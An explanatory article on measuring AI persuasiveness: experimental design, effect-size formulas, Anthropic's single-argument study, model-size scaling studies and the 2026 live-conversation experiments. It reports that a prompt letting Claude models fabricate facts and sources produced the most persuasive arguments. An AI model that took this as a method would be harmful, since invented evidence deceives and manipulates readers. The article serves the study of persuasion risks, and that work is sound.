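# Measuring AI Persuasiveness in Single Messages, Conversations and Human-AI Writing

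## What a persuasion experiment measures

AI persuasiveness is the capacity of an AI system, usually a large language model, to change what people think or do through the text it writes. Researchers measure it by having some participants read a text by the model or talk with it, then comparing their opinions or actions with those of participants who did not. Many of the early experiments, in 2023 and 2024, used one short text, such as an argument for a policy. The largest recent ones use live conversations and enrol thousands or tens of thousands of people. AI developers have also begun to publish such results alongside their models. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

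The persuader in such an experiment is the person or AI system that tries to change someone's opinion or action. The persuadee is the person whose opinion or action the researchers record.

### Persuasion and its outcomes

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. They treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion that bypasses the person's reasoning, for instance by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can examine and reject. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, instead treats persuasion and manipulation as separate things, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to recognise harmful manipulation in practice. An opinion scale cannot distinguish manipulation from rational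 persuasion, because either can produce the same ten-point shift. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" and count the model's manipulative tactics separately.

The outcome measured may be a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. A belief is something the persuadee accepts as true, an attitude is how favourably they regard a policy, person or thing, an intention is a plan to act, and a behaviour is the act itself. After a chat about a children's charity, a persuadee may believe that the charity spends its money well, think better of it and plan to give, but then give nothing. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) summarises the theory of planned behaviour, which offers one reason for such gaps. According to the theory, a person's intention depends on their attitude, whether others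 seem to approve of the action, and whether it seems feasible.

Some studies measure more than one of these outcomes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured attitudes in three of its four experiments, by averaging three 0–100 ratings of a policy stance. The fourth experiment measured behaviour, as the share of a £1 bonus that persuadees gave to Save the Children. Akbulut and colleagues had persuadees rate their belief from 0 to 100, then gave them two tasks, one asking for a commitment in principle and the other for a commitment of money.

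An easier method is to ask people how convincing a text seems. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) classes such ratings as proxies, since readers can judge an argument well made and keep their original opinion. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* outlines a dispute over whether the ratings at least put texts in the right order. In some studies, people who rated a message as more persuasive also tended to change more. Critics reply that this correlation reflects differences between people rather than between messages. An agreeable person may rate every advertisement highly and also respond to every advertisement, which would produce the correlation without showing which advertisement works better. Newer evidence supports using the ratings. In a long study, vaping-prevention advertisements that people found more persuasive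 at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping later on. Even so, ratings can at best rank texts, without estimating how far anyone's opinion moved.

Self-reported change has a related weakness. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), participants received material on sustainable habits as an essay, a chat or a game, then reported how far their views had shifted. No participant reported a decrease. Ordinary before-and-after ratings nearly always include some decreases, if only because people answer a little differently each time, so their absence here suggests that participants were partly reporting a shift in the direction they thought was intended.

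### Assignment, control groups and preregistration

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign which participants receive the persuasion attempt. Any initial differences between the groups in age, politics, stubbornness or traits that nobody measured are then due to chance. If people instead chose whether to discuss immigration with a chatbot, those who were already wavering might choose to do so more often, and researchers would mistake changes already under way for the chatbot's effect.

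This protection holds only if people stay in the experiment. If a tedious chat drives away the persuadees who disagree with it, the ones who remain look persuaded. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5.0% of persuadees left after being matched with a partner, and in two of the four experiments the dropout rate differed between conditions. The researchers recalculated AI's lead over the human persuaders under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, and the lead stayed above zero. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) handled the same problem by replacing each missing answer with the person's opinion from before the conversation, which assumes no change, and their main results held.

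The control group provides an estimate of what would have happened without the persuasion, so its design determines what the experiment measures. In the simplest design, the control group receives no message and only answers the questions. An active control group does a similar task without the persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, this group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject. Both groups therefore spent time typing to a chatbot, and any effect of that on their answers cancels out. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group turned over information cards that favoured one option. That study measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading, so the effect would probably be smaller than if the same conversation were compared with a neutral chat.

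Large experiments also allow many comparisons, across ten issues, several models and dozens of subgroups, for example, and about one in twenty will pass the usual statistical threshold by luck alone. Preregistration limits this. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists its key features: researchers fix the design and analysis in advance, post the plan publicly before they see any outcomes, and afterwards report every analysis they planned. Preregistration applies only to the work described in the plan. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, preregistered all four of their 2026 experiments but not the follow-up survey they ran some months later.

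### Two formulas for the effect

Most studies ask for the persuadee's opinion twice, before the persuasion (the pre-score) and after it (the post-score). The first common formula uses only the people who met the persuasion:

within-person change = average of (post − pre)

The second compares them with the control group and adjusts for where people started. Researchers fit the equation

post = a + b × treated + c × pre + error

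where "treated" is 1 for people who met the persuasion and 0 for the control group. The number b is the persuasive effect. Written out in group averages, it is

b = (treated post − control post) − c × (treated pre − control pre)

Suppose 200 people rate their support for a new tram line from 0 to 100. Half chat with a model that argues for the tram line, and the other half chat with a model about gardening.

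| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about the tram | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Chat about gardening | 40 | 45 | +5 |

The within-person change is 12 points, but the persuasive effect is only 7, because the people who talked about gardening also moved up by 5 without hearing any argument for trams. Opinions may drift like this because answering a question once makes people think about it, a news story breaks that day, or participants guess what the researchers hope to see. A study without a control group would report an effect of 12 points, and the researchers could not detect the error from its data. If opinions drift downwards instead, the within-person change understates the effect.

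Both groups in the table start at exactly 40. Real groups seldom do, since random assignment balances them only in the long run, and *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance* reports a general consensus in favour of adjusting the analysis for the remaining imbalance. Suppose the gardening group started at 42 and ended at 46.6. The difference between the final averages is 5.4, which is too low because the control group started higher. Subtracting one group's change from the other's gives 12 − 4.6 = 7.4, which is too high because change is correlated with the starting score, usually negatively, as Clifton and Clifton (2019) derive mathematically in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*. A high first answer is partly due to chance, such as a passing mood or a careless movement of the slider, which does not repeat, so people who start high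 tend to rise less. If someone who starts 10 points above another person ends on average only 8 points above, then c is 0.8, and the second formula gives 5.4 − 0.8 × (40 − 42) = 7.0, the same answer as before.

Recent large studies use versions of this second formula. Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 compared average post-scores between treated and control groups, adjusting for the pre-score. For most of the 2026 experiments, they added terms for the issue, the number of conversations the persuadee had already held, and the individual persuader and persuadee. They included the individual terms because conversations involving the same person are not independent. When 19 professional canvassers hold 975 conversations, the experiment tests the skill of 19 people, and treating the conversations as 975 separate tests would make the result look far more certain than it should.

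### Certainty and size

Any such estimate has a margin of error, which researchers usually state as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Suppose the tram experiment had 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). Without the pre-scores, the interval around the 7-point effect runs from 0.1 to 13.9. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the pre-score narrows it to between 2.8 and 11.2. Researchers would need about 280 people per group to get the same precision from final answers alone, which is a good part of why studies ask twice.

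An interval that excludes zero is evidence of some difference. In the 2026 experiments, AI moved attitudes 8.2 percentage points further than randomly chosen laypeople did, with an interval from 6.7 to 9.7. In the same study, coaching skilled debaters added an estimated 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. This interval includes zero, so coaching may have had no effect, but a gain of 2 points fits the data about as well. The data do rule out a gain of 5 points at the usual standard.

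A percentage point in these attitude studies is one unit on the 0–100 scale. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. The average doesn't show who moved. An effect of 7 could mean that everyone moved by 7, or that one person in ten moved by 70 and the rest didn't move. Percentage points also measure different things in different studies. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a propaganda experiment in which about 24% of people who had read no article agreed with a thesis, compared with 47% of those who had read a human-written article supporting it. That 23-point gap is a difference in the share of people who agree, not movement on an attitude scale, so comparing it with an attitude effect of 8 would be a mistake.

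Other studies use coarser scales. In a 2024 study of written arguments, the AI company Anthropic had people rate their agreement from 1 to 7. One step on that scale is a sixth of the range, or nearly 17 points out of 100. But multiplying by 17 doesn't convert these results into results from a 100-point slider, because someone who would have moved the slider from 52 to 58 may well tick the same box both times.

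The usual remedy is a standardised effect size, which divides the difference between group averages by the standard deviation. The most common version is Cohen's d:

d = (treated average − control average) / standard deviation

Hedges' g is the same quantity with a correction for small samples. The tram effect gives d = 7/25 = 0.28. The same 7 points would give d = 0.5 among people whose opinions varied less, with a standard deviation of 14, although the persuasion was no stronger. Clustering at the end of a scale can also raise d. *Under my umbrella* gives a hypothetical example of two experiments in which the treated and control groups differ by 2 points on a 0–6 scale. The value of d is 1.33 in one experiment and 1.89 in the other, where the whole treated group is at the top of the scale and its answers cannot vary. To guard against such clustering, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues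 with moderate initial support in part of their 2025 work.

Standardising also doesn't remove differences in what the studies measured. Hölbling and colleagues converted 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders to Hedges' g. Most measured attitudes on 5-point or 101-point scales, one counted how often people followed a persuader's advice in a quiz, and two used ratings of how effective a message seemed. A common unit lets researchers average these results, but the average doesn't clearly correspond to an amount of opinion change.

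### Settings and comparisons

Experiments on AI persuasion take place in three settings. In the single-message setting, the persuadee reads one self-contained text and cannot reply. In a conversation, the persuader and persuadee exchange messages over several turns. Each turn consists of one message from the persuadee and the persuader's reply. In human-AI writing, a person and a model produce the persuasive text together, by editing, selecting or drafting with suggestions.

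In every setting, researchers also choose an outcome and a human comparison group. The outcome can range from a rating on a slider to money given away. The human comparison group consists of the people whose persuasiveness is compared with the AI system's, whereas a control group does no persuading. If AI moves opinion by 12 points and the human persuaders move it by 10, AI's lead is 2 points, but the lead alone doesn't show whether both were highly persuasive or barely persuasive. The lead also depends on who the humans are, and in the 2026 experiments they ranged from unselected online workers to world champion debaters.

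The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, gives a reason to expect the setting to matter. In this model, people process a message by a central route, where they think through its arguments, or by a peripheral route, where they rely on cues such as the source's credibility. The route depends on their motivation and ability to think about the message, and opinions formed by the central route should last longer and guide behaviour more. A conversation could push people towards the central route because they have to put their own view into words and then get a reply to it. Closer thought helps only persuaders with good arguments, though, because it also exposes weak ones. Some conversations may also leave less room for such thought. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI systems' long, rapid replies in their 2026 experiments may have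 given persuadees little opportunity to argue back.

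## Testing a single written argument

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, Esin Durmus and colleagues' study of written arguments. The models it tested are long out of date, but its design is still worth examining because later experiments kept some of its choices and changed others, and because other researchers have reanalysed the data Anthropic released.

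### Anthropic's procedure and findings

The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have settled views, such as online content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration. They reasoned that these opinions would change more easily than opinions on familiar partisan disputes. Each topic had a supporting and an opposing claim, for 56 in all. One claim was that "emotional AI companions should be regulated".

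For every claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, knowing that the most persuasive author would earn a bonus. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length for the same claims, using four prompts. One prompt was to write a case that would convince a doubtful or opposed reader. Another was to act as an expert persuasive writer and mix emotion, logic and credibility. A third was to use convincing logical reasoning, and the last was to write a deceptive argument, with freedom to make up facts, statistics and sources.

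Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read one argument for it, and rated the claim again. Three readers judged each argument, and its score was the average change in their ratings. The study had 3,832 participants, and the released data contain 3,939 pairs of ratings, according to *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026). Most readers must therefore have judged only one argument.

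The human writers scored highest, followed closely by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Newer models scored higher than older ones of the same class. Claude 3 Haiku beat Claude Instant 1.2 among the small models, and Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 2 and Claude 1.3 among the large ones. The deceptive prompt did best overall, which Anthropic took as a sign that readers may not check what they read. Logic and evidence worked better than rhetorical and emotional language.

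The deceptive prompt also complicates the comparison with people, because it supplied a quarter of each model's score and the human writers were not asked to make things up. If Claude 3 Opus followed the overall pattern, its score would have been somewhat lower without that prompt.

### How many readers and messages a test needs

Three readers reveal very little about one argument. To see how little, one needs a figure for how widely individual readers differ. Labruna and colleagues trained a small neural network on Anthropic's data to predict readers' responses, and its typical error was 0.82 of a step on the seven-point scale. Taking that as a rough measure of the spread, the 95% margin of error for one argument is

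1.96 × 0.82 / √3 ≈ 0.93

Each argument in the study had three readers, and most readers moved by either zero steps or one, so the margin of error for one argument is about as large as the effect. For the difference between two arguments, the margin grows to about 1.3 steps. Anthropic published a human argument and a Claude 3 Opus argument about AI companions that had received equal scores, but with so few readers, two arguments of quite different strength could easily tie. Narrowing the margin for one argument to a quarter of a step would take about 42 readers.

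Pooling ratings across all 56 claims and four prompts narrows the margin of error. Each model wrote 224 arguments and received 672 ratings, for a margin of about 0.06 of a step. The human writers' 168 arguments received 504 ratings, for a margin of 0.07. The margin on the difference between a model and the human writers is then a little under 0.1. The study would more often than not have missed a true gap smaller than that, and Anthropic's correction for multiple comparisons made small gaps even harder to detect. The result therefore places Claude 3 Opus near the human writers but doesn't establish that they were equal.

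Attempts to use the same data to predict which individual readers would be persuaded have gone badly. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, scored each argument on 55 features of its wording, such as statistics, appeals to authority and emotional language, and used them to make this prediction. The predictions were right 53% of the time. Only about a third of the readers counted as persuaded, so predicting "not persuaded" every time would have been right more often. The features may miss what makes an argument work, but the result is also consistent with the outcome depending more on the reader than on the argument.

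Readers are only one source of uncertainty. A writer's messages also vary in quality, and a test samples only a few of them. If a writer produces m messages and n people read each one, then

(standard error)² = τ²/m + σ²/(m × n)

Here τ is the spread in true effect between one writer's messages and σ is the spread between readers. Extra readers shrink only the second term. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 political messages on 25,982 Americans and provides the best available estimate of τ, 3.42 percentage points. With that value, the uncertainty that remains with unlimited readers is as follows.

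| Messages per writer | Margin of error with unlimited readers |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.7 points |
| 3 | ±3.9 points |
| 10 | ±2.1 points |
| 30 | ±1.2 points |
| 50 | ±0.9 points |

The average effect in that study was 5.8 points, so a test with one message per writer could produce almost any estimate of the writer's persuasiveness, however many people read the message. The margins matter when researchers want to know how persuasive a model or a person is in general, but not when a campaign wants to know whether one particular leaflet works.

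The formula also shows that three readers per argument was a sensible choice for Anthropic's main purpose. If the total number of readers is fixed, m × n is constant and so is the second term, but the first term falls as the number of messages rises. Spreading readers thinly over many arguments therefore gives the best estimate of a model's average, but it reveals hardly anything about each argument.

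### Average prompt or best prompt

Anthropic averaged each model's results over the four prompts, which estimates how persuasive the model would be for a user who picked one of them at random. A campaigner or propagandist would try several prompts and keep the one that worked best, so the result from the model's best prompt is closer to what they could achieve.

The two measures can rank models differently. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested chatbots in conversations using two prompts, a plain request to persuade and an instruction to persuade with information. The figures below show how many percentage points each chatbot added to the share of people who took its side.

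| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Average | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | 14.9 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

Grok 4 scores slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on the average but lower on the better prompt, so the choice of summary can reverse their order. Neither difference exceeds its margin of error, so the table doesn't establish which model is more persuasive.

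Reporting only the best prompt's score tends to overstate its effect, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. In Anthropic's study, each combination of model and prompt had 168 ratings, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 of a step. Even if all four prompts were equally good, the top score would overstate the truth by about that much on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on half of the claims and measuring its effect on the other half. They would also have to treat people and models alike, because it is unfair to compare a model's best prompt with the average of three human writers when one of those writers was probably better than the other two.

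### Drift, eagerness to please and anchoring

Anthropic's control condition used undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water. Participants rated a fact, read an argument against it by Claude 2, and rated it again. The average change in rating was close to zero. This is evidence that participants weren't answering at random or accepting whatever they read.

The control using factual claims doesn't measure how ratings of open questions behave. Someone who knows that water freezes at 0°C can give the same answer twice without thinking, and would look foolish changing it to please the researchers. But a person who has never considered the ethics of space exploration has no settled answer to repeat, so their rating is more likely to drift, as in the tram example, and they can raise it a step to please the researchers without looking foolish. Anthropic acknowledged that some participants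 may have felt they should appear persuadable.

Pairing opposing claims protects against some bias that the control doesn't. If thinking about AI companions for a few minutes makes people favour regulation a little more, scores for the claim that supports regulation rise, scores for the opposing claim fall by about as much, and the average barely changes. Readers' eagerness to please doesn't cancel out in this way, because it pushes them towards whichever claim the argument supports, so it could inflate every score in the study. It would affect the comparison between models less, as long as readers were about equally eager to please whichever text they read.

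Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind, works in the opposite direction. A reader who gave a rating of 4 a few minutes earlier may feel that 6 would be inconsistent and settle for 5, or stay at 4. Anthropic raised this possibility itself, noting that most participants had moved by no more than one step. The seven-point scale may have produced some of the same pattern because it misses small shifts. Anyone who started at 7 couldn't move up at all, which is why Gong and colleagues removed readers with extreme first ratings before their analysis.

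One remedy is to ask only once, after the message, and to compare readers with a control group. Nobody then has a first answer to stick to, but the study needs far more people for the same precision, nearly three times as many in the tram example above. Researchers disagree about whether the remedy is necessary. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in a 2021 paper that asking twice makes survey experiments more precise without altering the effects they measure. Anthropic's data can't show whether asking twice altered the effect in its own study, because every participant gave a first rating.

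### Gaps that later studies took up

Anthropic listed other limits of its study. Readers saw a single argument and couldn't question it or object, although much real persuasion happens through such exchanges. The human writers may have been skilled, but they weren't experts in persuasion. The study didn't test model drafts edited by a person, which could have been better than arguments by either alone. All the participants spoke English, and the topics mattered mainly in the United States. The researchers didn't record any actions or contact readers again later. They also tried having models score the arguments instead of people, but the scores matched human ratings poorly.

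Much of the later work addresses some of these limits by using live conversations, professional persuaders, joint writing and real donations. Two other research programmes still used single messages but improved the measurement.

### Policy messages and a neutral control

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments on 4,829 Americans, run with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in November and December 2022, well before Anthropic's study appeared. Participants rated a policy, read a message of roughly 150 to 300 words and rated the policy again. The control group did the same with a text on an irrelevant subject, such as the history of skiing. Because this group answered the same open question twice, the change in its ratings can be used to estimate drift, which Anthropic's control did not allow.

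The researchers expected small effects, so they measured support for the policy on a fine-grained scale, the average of five ratings from 0 to 100. In the first two experiments, before assigning participants to groups, they excluded anyone who already scored above 95, since those people's support had little room to increase. For each of these experiments, they collected 50 messages written by AI and 50 written by online participants who already supported the policy. The most persuasive human writer would receive $100.

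| Policy | AI messages | Human messages |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban in public places | 3.6 (1.9 to 5.3) | 3.4 (1.7 to 5.1) |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.8 (0.7 to 2.9) | 2.4 (1.2 to 3.5) |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, paid parental leave, automatic voter registration | 3.2 (2.3 to 4.0) | not tested |

The figures are persuasive effects in points, with 95% confidence intervals. The AI messages clearly moved opinion, even on gun control, where American views are highly polarised. It is less clear how they compare with human messages. On the smoking ban, the AI messages moved opinion 0.3 points more than the human ones (−1.6 to 2.1). On assault weapons, they moved it 0.5 points less (−1.7 to 0.7). These results rule out a gap of 3 points on either issue, but they are consistent with a gap of 1.5 points in the AI's favour on smoking and in people's favour on guns. A gap of that size would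 be close to the AI messages' whole effect on gun control.

The AI messages were also longer than the human ones, at 189 words to 158 on smoking and 285 to 242 on assault weapons. The extra length may have made them more persuasive, if readers treat a longer text as better supported, or less persuasive, if readers lose patience. The experiments can't separate the effect of length from that of authorship. In the second experiment, 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it.

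In the first two experiments combined, the effect of the AI messages was about 5 points smaller among strong Republicans than among strong Democrats. It was also larger among people who already supported the policy more, by about 1 point for every 20 points of initial support. These analyses were exploratory, and all the messages in these two experiments argued for restrictions that Democrats tend to favour, so the pattern might be different for messages in favour of gun rights.

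Using a neutral text as the control doesn't rule out that participants change their answers to please the researchers. Someone who reads an argument for a smoking ban can guess which answer the researchers want much more easily than someone who reads about skiing. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it unlikely to explain their results, citing earlier research that found little sign of such behaviour in online survey experiments.

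### Model size and diminishing returns

Anthropic described its results as a scaling trend, in which models become more persuasive as they become larger and more capable. But successive generations of Claude differed in both training and size, so comparing them can't show which caused the improvement. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues took 22 openly available models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. None had been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers trained them all on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and good responses. They added two commercial models whose sizes are secret, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

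Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as border restrictions and the electoral college. In April and May 2024, the researchers assigned 75% of participants to read one of these messages, 5% to read a human-written message and 20% to read nothing. All participants then rated the issue on four scales from 0 to 100. They had not rated it beforehand, so an earlier answer could not anchor their ratings. Based on the assignment probabilities, about 350 participants read messages from each of the smallest models and about 2,400 read messages from each commercial model.

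A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, with an interval from 4.1 to 7.5. This is more than the 2 to 4 points Bai and colleagues found. The difference could arise because giving a first rating makes people reluctant to change it, but the two studies also used different models, issues and control groups, so it isn't good evidence of anchoring.

Larger models were more persuasive, with sharply diminishing returns. In the preregistered analysis, the gain depended on the ratio between two models' sizes:

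gain in points = 1.26 × ln(larger size / smaller size)

Doubling a model's size adds 0.9 points by this formula, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.9. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters therefore adds as much persuasiveness as going from 70 to 700 billion, although the second step takes ten times as many additional parameters. Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

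Forecasts depend on the exact shape of the curve. The preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) called the pattern a law. For the published version, the researchers compared five curves, and a log-logistic curve, which flattens more as models grow, fit best. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, compared with 2.9 points by the formula above. A power law, another of the five, could put the gain for future models as high as 5 points. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the other 23, the average errors of these three curves were 1.40, 1.47 and 1.51. These errors are too close to give much basis for choosing between the forecasts, and the researchers present the comparison as exploratory.

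The researchers also looked for the reason larger models did better. Message length, readability, and moral and emotional wording did not significantly predict which models were persuasive, but whether a message was legible, on topic and on the side it was supposed to argue did. Once the researchers adjusted for these three requirements, model size no longer had a significant effect. Some of the smallest models evidently had trouble producing a relevant argument, whereas the two commercial models had perfect scores and could not improve on this measure. The researchers didn't assign this ability at random, so it may stand in for some other skill that they didn't measure.

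None of the 24 models wrote messages that were significantly more persuasive than the human ones. The small number of messages again limits the comparison, because there were only ten human messages, one per issue. The researchers picked these from an earlier study where they had proved persuasive, so they represent tested political messages more than people's writing in general.

The apparent ceiling of about 12 points applies to a setting in which the prompts simply requested a persuasive message, the models had no information about the reader, and nobody had trained them to persuade. The authors therefore think a single message may be able to persuade more than this, and they left open whether model size would matter more in conversation. Together with Anthropic's results, their findings suggest that something other than size, probably training, contributed a good deal to the improvement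 from one Claude generation to the next.

### What the design is still good for

The models in all these studies date from 2022 to 2024, and Chen and colleagues already called such models outdated in March 2026, so the numbers can't be applied to current systems. Testing a single written argument is still a usable method for those systems, and it has practical advantages over testing a live conversation.

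Testing a single written argument is quick, because each participant needs only a few minutes and the model writes its messages in advance. This let Hackenburg and colleagues compare 24 models in one experiment. Researchers can also repeat the test by showing exactly the same text to new readers years later or in another country, whereas no two conversations are the same. All three teams published their messages, so anyone can check what readers saw.

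A fixed text also makes it easy to change one thing at a time. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 use personal data to tailor political messages to individual readers, and compared them with generic messages from the same model. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring made no significant difference. In a conversation, a chatbot that knows more about its partner may also ask different questions and talk for longer, which makes such a comparison harder to interpret.

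Much real persuasion happens through a single written message. Hackenburg and colleagues compare their messages to social media posts, adverts, emails and short opinion articles, which advocacy groups send out routinely. For these, a test with one message and no reply is closer to reality than a ten-minute chat. The main difference is that survey participants are paid to read to the end, while most people who receive a political email delete it. If an email shifts its readers' views by 4 points and one recipient in twenty reads it, the average shift across the mailing list is 0.2 points.

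## Testing a live conversation

In a live conversation, the persuadee can object, ask for evidence or change the subject, and the persuader can respond, so no two persuadees read the same text. Researchers have to decide how long the conversation may last, who waits for whom and what each side knows about the other, and these choices affect the result. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues illustrate most of these choices. The team worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and used a website that paired persuadees with either AI systems or people.

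### How the 2026 experiments ran

The website opened for set four-hour windows each day so that human persuaders and persuadees would be online together. In three of the four experiments, each persuadee first rated one of ten British policy stances, and the software then randomly assigned them to an AI system, a human persuader or the control group. AI systems were always available but human persuaders could be busy, so persuadees assigned to humans waited longer and more often went unmatched. This could have left human persuaders with unusually patient persuadees, but the researchers report that neither the wait nor the missed matches altered AI's lead.

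The two sides strictly alternated messages for 2 to 10 turns. The persuadee could stop after the second turn, and the software ended the conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes. The median conversation about a policy lasted 6 turns and 14 minutes, and the median in the donation experiment was 5 turns and 10 minutes.

The researchers also had to ensure that the human persuaders wrote their own messages. They disabled copying and pasting for everyone and stopped human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. These rules made it hard to borrow text from a chatbot, but they also prevented persuaders from pasting in prepared answers, as real campaigners do. The researchers acknowledge that the rules may have slowed the humans down. That could matter a good deal, because the same experiments link AI's lead to how much information it can supply in the time available.

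After its neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o, the control group rated the same policy again. This group is essential for estimating how persuasive each kind of persuader was, but it has no bearing on the gap between them:

(AI − control) − (human − control) = AI − human

A flaw in the control would therefore distort both effects without changing AI's lead. One possible flaw is that nobody in the control group had a neutral chat with a person. If talking to a person changes people's ratings in a way that talking to a machine doesn't, that change is counted as part of the human persuaders' effect.

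### The regression, term by term

For the three policy experiments, the researchers fitted a regression that treats a persuadee's final rating as a sum of several influences:

post = pre + issue + group + attempt + persuader + persuadee + error

| Term | What it stands for | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| pre | Rating before the conversation | People who start high tend to finish high |
| issue | Which of the ten policies they discussed | Ratings may drift more on some policies than on others |
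| group | AI, one type of human persuader, or control | Gives the persuasive effect of each group relative to the control |
| attempt | How many conversations the persuadee has already had | Practice or boredom may shift the answers |
| persuader | An adjustment for each individual persuader | Some persuaders may be better than others |
| persuadee | An adjustment for each individual persuadee | Some people may finish higher than others whoever they talk to |

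The last two adjustments are random intercepts, which is why statisticians call this a mixed-effects regression. The researchers assume that the adjustments follow a bell curve centred on zero and estimate its width, instead of estimating each individual's adjustment separately. This pulls the estimate for a persuader who did very well in a handful of conversations back towards the average, since a few good results may be luck.

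The more persuaders differ in ability, the more certainty the study loses by using only a few of them. The formula for single messages in the previous section also works here, with persuaders in place of messages. For example, the 19 professional canvassers held about 51 conversations each. If results varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the canvassers' true abilities had a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin of error for the group would be ±2.2 points. An analysis that ignored which canvasser held each conversation would report ±1.3. In the first two experiments, the estimated standard deviation between human persuaders of the same type was only about 0.7 points. With that value in place of 4, both methods give about ±1.3. The adjustment therefore probably made little difference, but the researchers could not have known this when they planned the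 analysis.

The donation experiment used a simpler regression because each persuadee took part only once, so it needed no terms for the persuadee or for earlier conversations. The regression adjusts for age, political ideology, and the person's initial support for the charity and willingness to donate.

### Repeat participants, early exits and dropout

In the three policy experiments, 4,055 persuadees held 16,088 conversations, or about four each. Repeat participation makes a study cheaper and lets the same person talk to both an AI system and a human. But after one conversation, a person may guess the purpose of the next or may have learned to recognise AI writing. The "attempt" term removes a steady drift in ratings from one conversation to the next. It doesn't detect whether people become harder to persuade, because that would change the size of the persuasive effect and not just the level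 of the ratings. Looking only at each person's first session is a more direct check, and AI still led in those sessions.

Conversations also vary in length, partly because the persuadee decides when to stop. In the second experiment, persuadees stayed for an average of 6.5 turns with AI and 4.7 turns with the human debaters. People who are interested or wavering probably stay longer, while those who have made up their minds leave, so long conversations could show more opinion change than short ones even if the extra turns did nothing. Analyzing everyone who gave a final rating, however long they stayed, is therefore safer than comparing long conversations with short ones. That analysis measures what a persuader achieves in the time they can hold someone's attention. To measure the effect of length itself, researchers have to assign the length at random.

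Persuadees who leave without giving a final rating are a more serious problem. In the first two experiments, this happened less often in the AI and control groups than in the human groups. AI still led when the researchers calculated Lee bounds, which involves removing people from the group with less dropout until the two groups are comparable.

Suppose that 1,000 persuadees are paired with an AI system and 1,000 with a human, and that 960 and 940 of them give a final rating. The AI group then has 20 extra finishers, people who would have left if they had been paired with a human. Nobody knows which 20 they are, so the method uses the two extreme cases. Suppose the AI group's average rating rose by 14 points and the human group's by 9, giving the AI a lead of 5 points.

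- If the 20 extra finishers were those who moved furthest towards the AI's side, by 62 points on average, the other 940 rose by 13.0 points, and the lead is 4.
- If they were those who moved furthest away, by 34 points on average, the other 940 rose by 15.0 points, and the lead is 6.

The true lead for people who would have stayed with either partner is therefore between 4 and 6 points, apart from sampling error. The method assumes that everyone who would have stayed with a human would also have stayed with an AI system. It also gives a narrow range only when the dropout rates are close. If only 860 people in the human group had finished, and changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, the lower bound would fall to about 1 point.

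Privacy can also prevent researchers from publishing transcripts, because persuadees reveal things about themselves in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example transcripts and the measures they computed from the rest. They withheld the others because many contained personal data, and because transcripts that record how much each person's views changed could help someone train a more persuasive model. Outsiders can therefore repeat the statistical analysis but can't read most of what the persuaders wrote.

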